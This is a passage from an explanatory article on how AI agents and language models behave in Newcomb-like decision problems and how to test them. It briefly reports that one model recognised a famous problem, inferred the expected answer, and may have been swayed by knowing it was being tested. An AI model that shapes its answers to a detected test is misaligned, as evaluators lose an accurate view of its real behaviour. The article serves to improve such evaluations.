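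The models were less consistent in a three-player game where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The same kind of calculation again gives a threshold of 50 per cent, but Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time.

Agents can also cooperate out of concern for each other, as Schwarz's altruistic twins do. To check for this, the researchers had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. This suggests evidential or functional reasoning, but cooperation is consistent with both.

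The study then uses Oesterheld and colleagues' question set to measure similarity. In one experiment, the models were told that the similarity score came from a named set of questions, such as the Newcomb set, a personality test or a benchmark of moral dilemmas. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude even cooperated based on scores they were told came from random die rolls or coin tosses.

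In another experiment, the researchers calculated real similarity scores by giving pairs of models 150 questions from the Newcomb set and counting how often their answers matched. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing their score, and earned 1.43 points on average. Models that always defected would average 1 point, and models that always cooperated would average 2. With scores from the moral dilemmas, they averaged 1.73. When the models judged their similarity themselves, from each other's answers and reasoning on the Newcomb set, they averaged 1.55.

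Two models can give matching answers on the Newcomb set without having similar attitudes, so matching answers may be a poor measure of similarity. The current set contains only 130 attitude questions, so a random sample of 150 questions probably included many capability questions. Two models that know the theories well will agree on those even if one favours EDT and the other CDT. Agreement on attitude questions alone would better predict whether two models will make the same choice against each other.

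### Agents that learn from rewards

Language models are trained on text that discusses Newcomb's problem, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can start without that background and adjust its behaviour to the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, studied what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policy. According to the summary in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the main result is that agents that learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never reach the best policy.

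The running example shows why. Let r be the probability that the agent takes only B2. The predictor reads r and fills B2 with probability 0.2 + 0.6r, and the agent then samples its act. While r is roughly constant, the agent finds B2 full equally often after either act, so taking both boxes earns $1 more on average. The agent therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers r, and the predictor fills B2 less often. Each act now earns less on average, but taking both boxes still earns $1 more. The process ends at r = 0, where the agent earns an average of $3, although always taking only B2 would earn an average of $8.

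Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids this by comparing whole policies. They use the same prizes, $1 and $10, and a predictor whose accuracy α ranges from 0.5 to 1. At an accuracy of 0.8, the average payoff of a policy is

10(0.2 + 0.6r) + (1 − r) = 3 + 5r,

which is highest at r = 1. In general, the payoff rises with r when α exceeds 0.55. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent took only B2 above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

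This experiment tested planning, since Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and left it nothing to learn. The infra-Bayesian method also had little effect. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible models where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, and ranks policies by their worst result across the set. When the agent knows every number in the problem, the set contains only one model, and the worst case is the ordinary average. Any agent that chose the policy with the highest average would have behaved the same way. Aryal and colleagues say the agent takes one box "for the correct reason", unlike EDT, but its choices in this experiment can't show that.

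The worst-case rule mattered in a different experiment, where an agent repeatedly chose between two arms. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher reward sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but a standard Bayesian agent assigned only a 1 per cent probability to being in one, its catastrophe rate was 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution was a disadvantage when 99 per cent of worlds were safe. Its median loss relative to the best policy was then 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probabilities.

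Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which may push them towards CDT, according to an argument cited in Anthropic's system card. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer might draw many answers from one model and score each by its average payoff against the others. If a share q of the answers cooperate, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting earns more for every q, so reinforcing the higher-scoring answers drives out cooperation until every copy earns 1 instead of 3. If the developer instead scored each answer against an exact duplicate, cooperating would earn 3 and defecting 1, so training would favour cooperation. Which theory's advice the agent learns therefore depends on the developer's scoring rule, just as it depends on the programmer's choice of encoding.

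### Software, and turning stories into programs

No single tool here takes a problem from its story to a comparison with all six theories.

| Tool | What it provides | What the tester has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell `observe` library | exact probabilities for small programs | interventions, made by editing the program |
| ProbLog counterfactual solvers | probabilities after evidence and interventions | payoffs and a search over acts or policies |
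| Causal-diagram libraries | effects of interventions on a graph | a judgement about which arrows are causal, and a variable for the agent's policy |
| Code from Kundu and colleagues | language models' choices in five games | Newcomb-like stories and a key for each theory |
| Code from Aryal and colleagues | agents that plan against a predictor reading their policy | stories in words and an interface to language models |

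A tester could combine them by using the Haskell library to compute the answer key and the framework from Kundu and colleagues to put the questions to models. The first step, turning a story into a program, is the hardest to automate. Language models are an obvious candidate because they already do something similar when they reason about a problem. In the XOR blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 set out the two conditions under which the message arrives, then calculated what EDT, CDT and FDT would each do.

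But a model may encode the same story differently each time. Kundu and colleagues print three answers from Gemma at a similarity of 60 per cent. In one, Gemma assumed that the opponent had a 60 per cent chance of reaching the same conclusion and would otherwise play independently, and it cooperated. In another answer to the same prompt, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the opponent did, so both players would defect, and it defected.

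A tester who has a model write the program should therefore ask for several independent versions and run the same queries on all of them. Comparing the joint distributions is not enough, since all four Newcomb programs would pass that check. The tester also has to intervene on the choice, which would expose a choice-first program, and compare the value of each policy. The tester can also have a second model turn the program back into a story and a third encode the new story. Any change in the answers shows that the wording failed to convey something.

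### What can spoil a test

An agent may answer a famous problem from memory. In the same transcript, Mythos 5 identified XOR blackmail by name, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and inferred that the question expected a refusal. Anthropic notes that the model's awareness of being tested may also have influenced its choice. To check for such effects, the tester can put the same program into an unfamiliar story and choose numbers that reverse the famous answer, such as an accuracy of 52 per cent. If the agent reasons from the payoffs, its choice should depend on the numbers rather than the story.

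A model's advice may also differ from its actions. DTBench's attitude questions test what a model recommends, whereas Kundu and colleagues have models play for points. One can check for a difference by presenting the same program both as a question about someone else and as a game the model plays.

Newcomb's problem is unusually easy to stage with an AI agent, because the tester can run the agent once to make the forecast and again to get the choice. But if the two runs are independent, the predictor has no skill. Suppose the agent takes only B2 in 70 per cent of runs. The forecast is then right for 70 per cent of the runs in which the agent takes only B2 and 30 per cent of those in which it takes both. These figures add up to 1, which means no skill by the condition derived earlier for EDT. The tester needs to use the same random seed for both runs, so that they give the same answer, and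 then flip one forecast in five. The claim that the predictor is right 4 times in 5 will then be true.

An agent's choices can depend as much on a problem's wording as on its content. When Kundu and colleagues described the players as a percentage "different" instead of "similar", Gemma cooperated only when the players were 0 per cent different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated. Gemini's choices hardly changed. A tester should write several versions of each problem, including one with the opposite framing and one with the options reversed, and report how much the results vary between versions. Running a single version more times only gives a more precise measure of the response to that version.

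An agent may not believe what the story says about the predictor. If it thinks that nobody could predict it better than chance, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Testers can check this by asking the agent, in a separate conversation, how likely B2 is to be full if it takes only B2 and if it takes both. With prizes of $1 and $10, taking both boxes fits EDT as well as CDT unless the first probability is more than 10 percentage points higher than the second. By contrast, the models that accepted coin tosses as a sign of similarity believed too readily. Kundu and colleagues also warn that publicising fabricated signals may make later models less inclined to trust a test.

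Finally, the answer key may depend on an encoding that the agent has no reason to share. Kundu and colleagues first used the sentence "you are X% similar to your opponent" and found that models interpreted it in at least three ways. They then rewrote it to refer to how the two agents reason and reach conclusions, but a few models still assumed that an opponent who didn't match them would do the opposite. On that reading, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting 3 − 2b, so EDT's threshold for cooperating is 75 per cent instead of 50. An agent that defects at 70 per cent similarity might therefore be following CDT, or following EDT under a different encoding. The tester can compute the key under each plausible encoding and keep only the similarities at which the answers agree, such as 40 and 90 per cent, or add a sentence to the story that rules out all but one reading.
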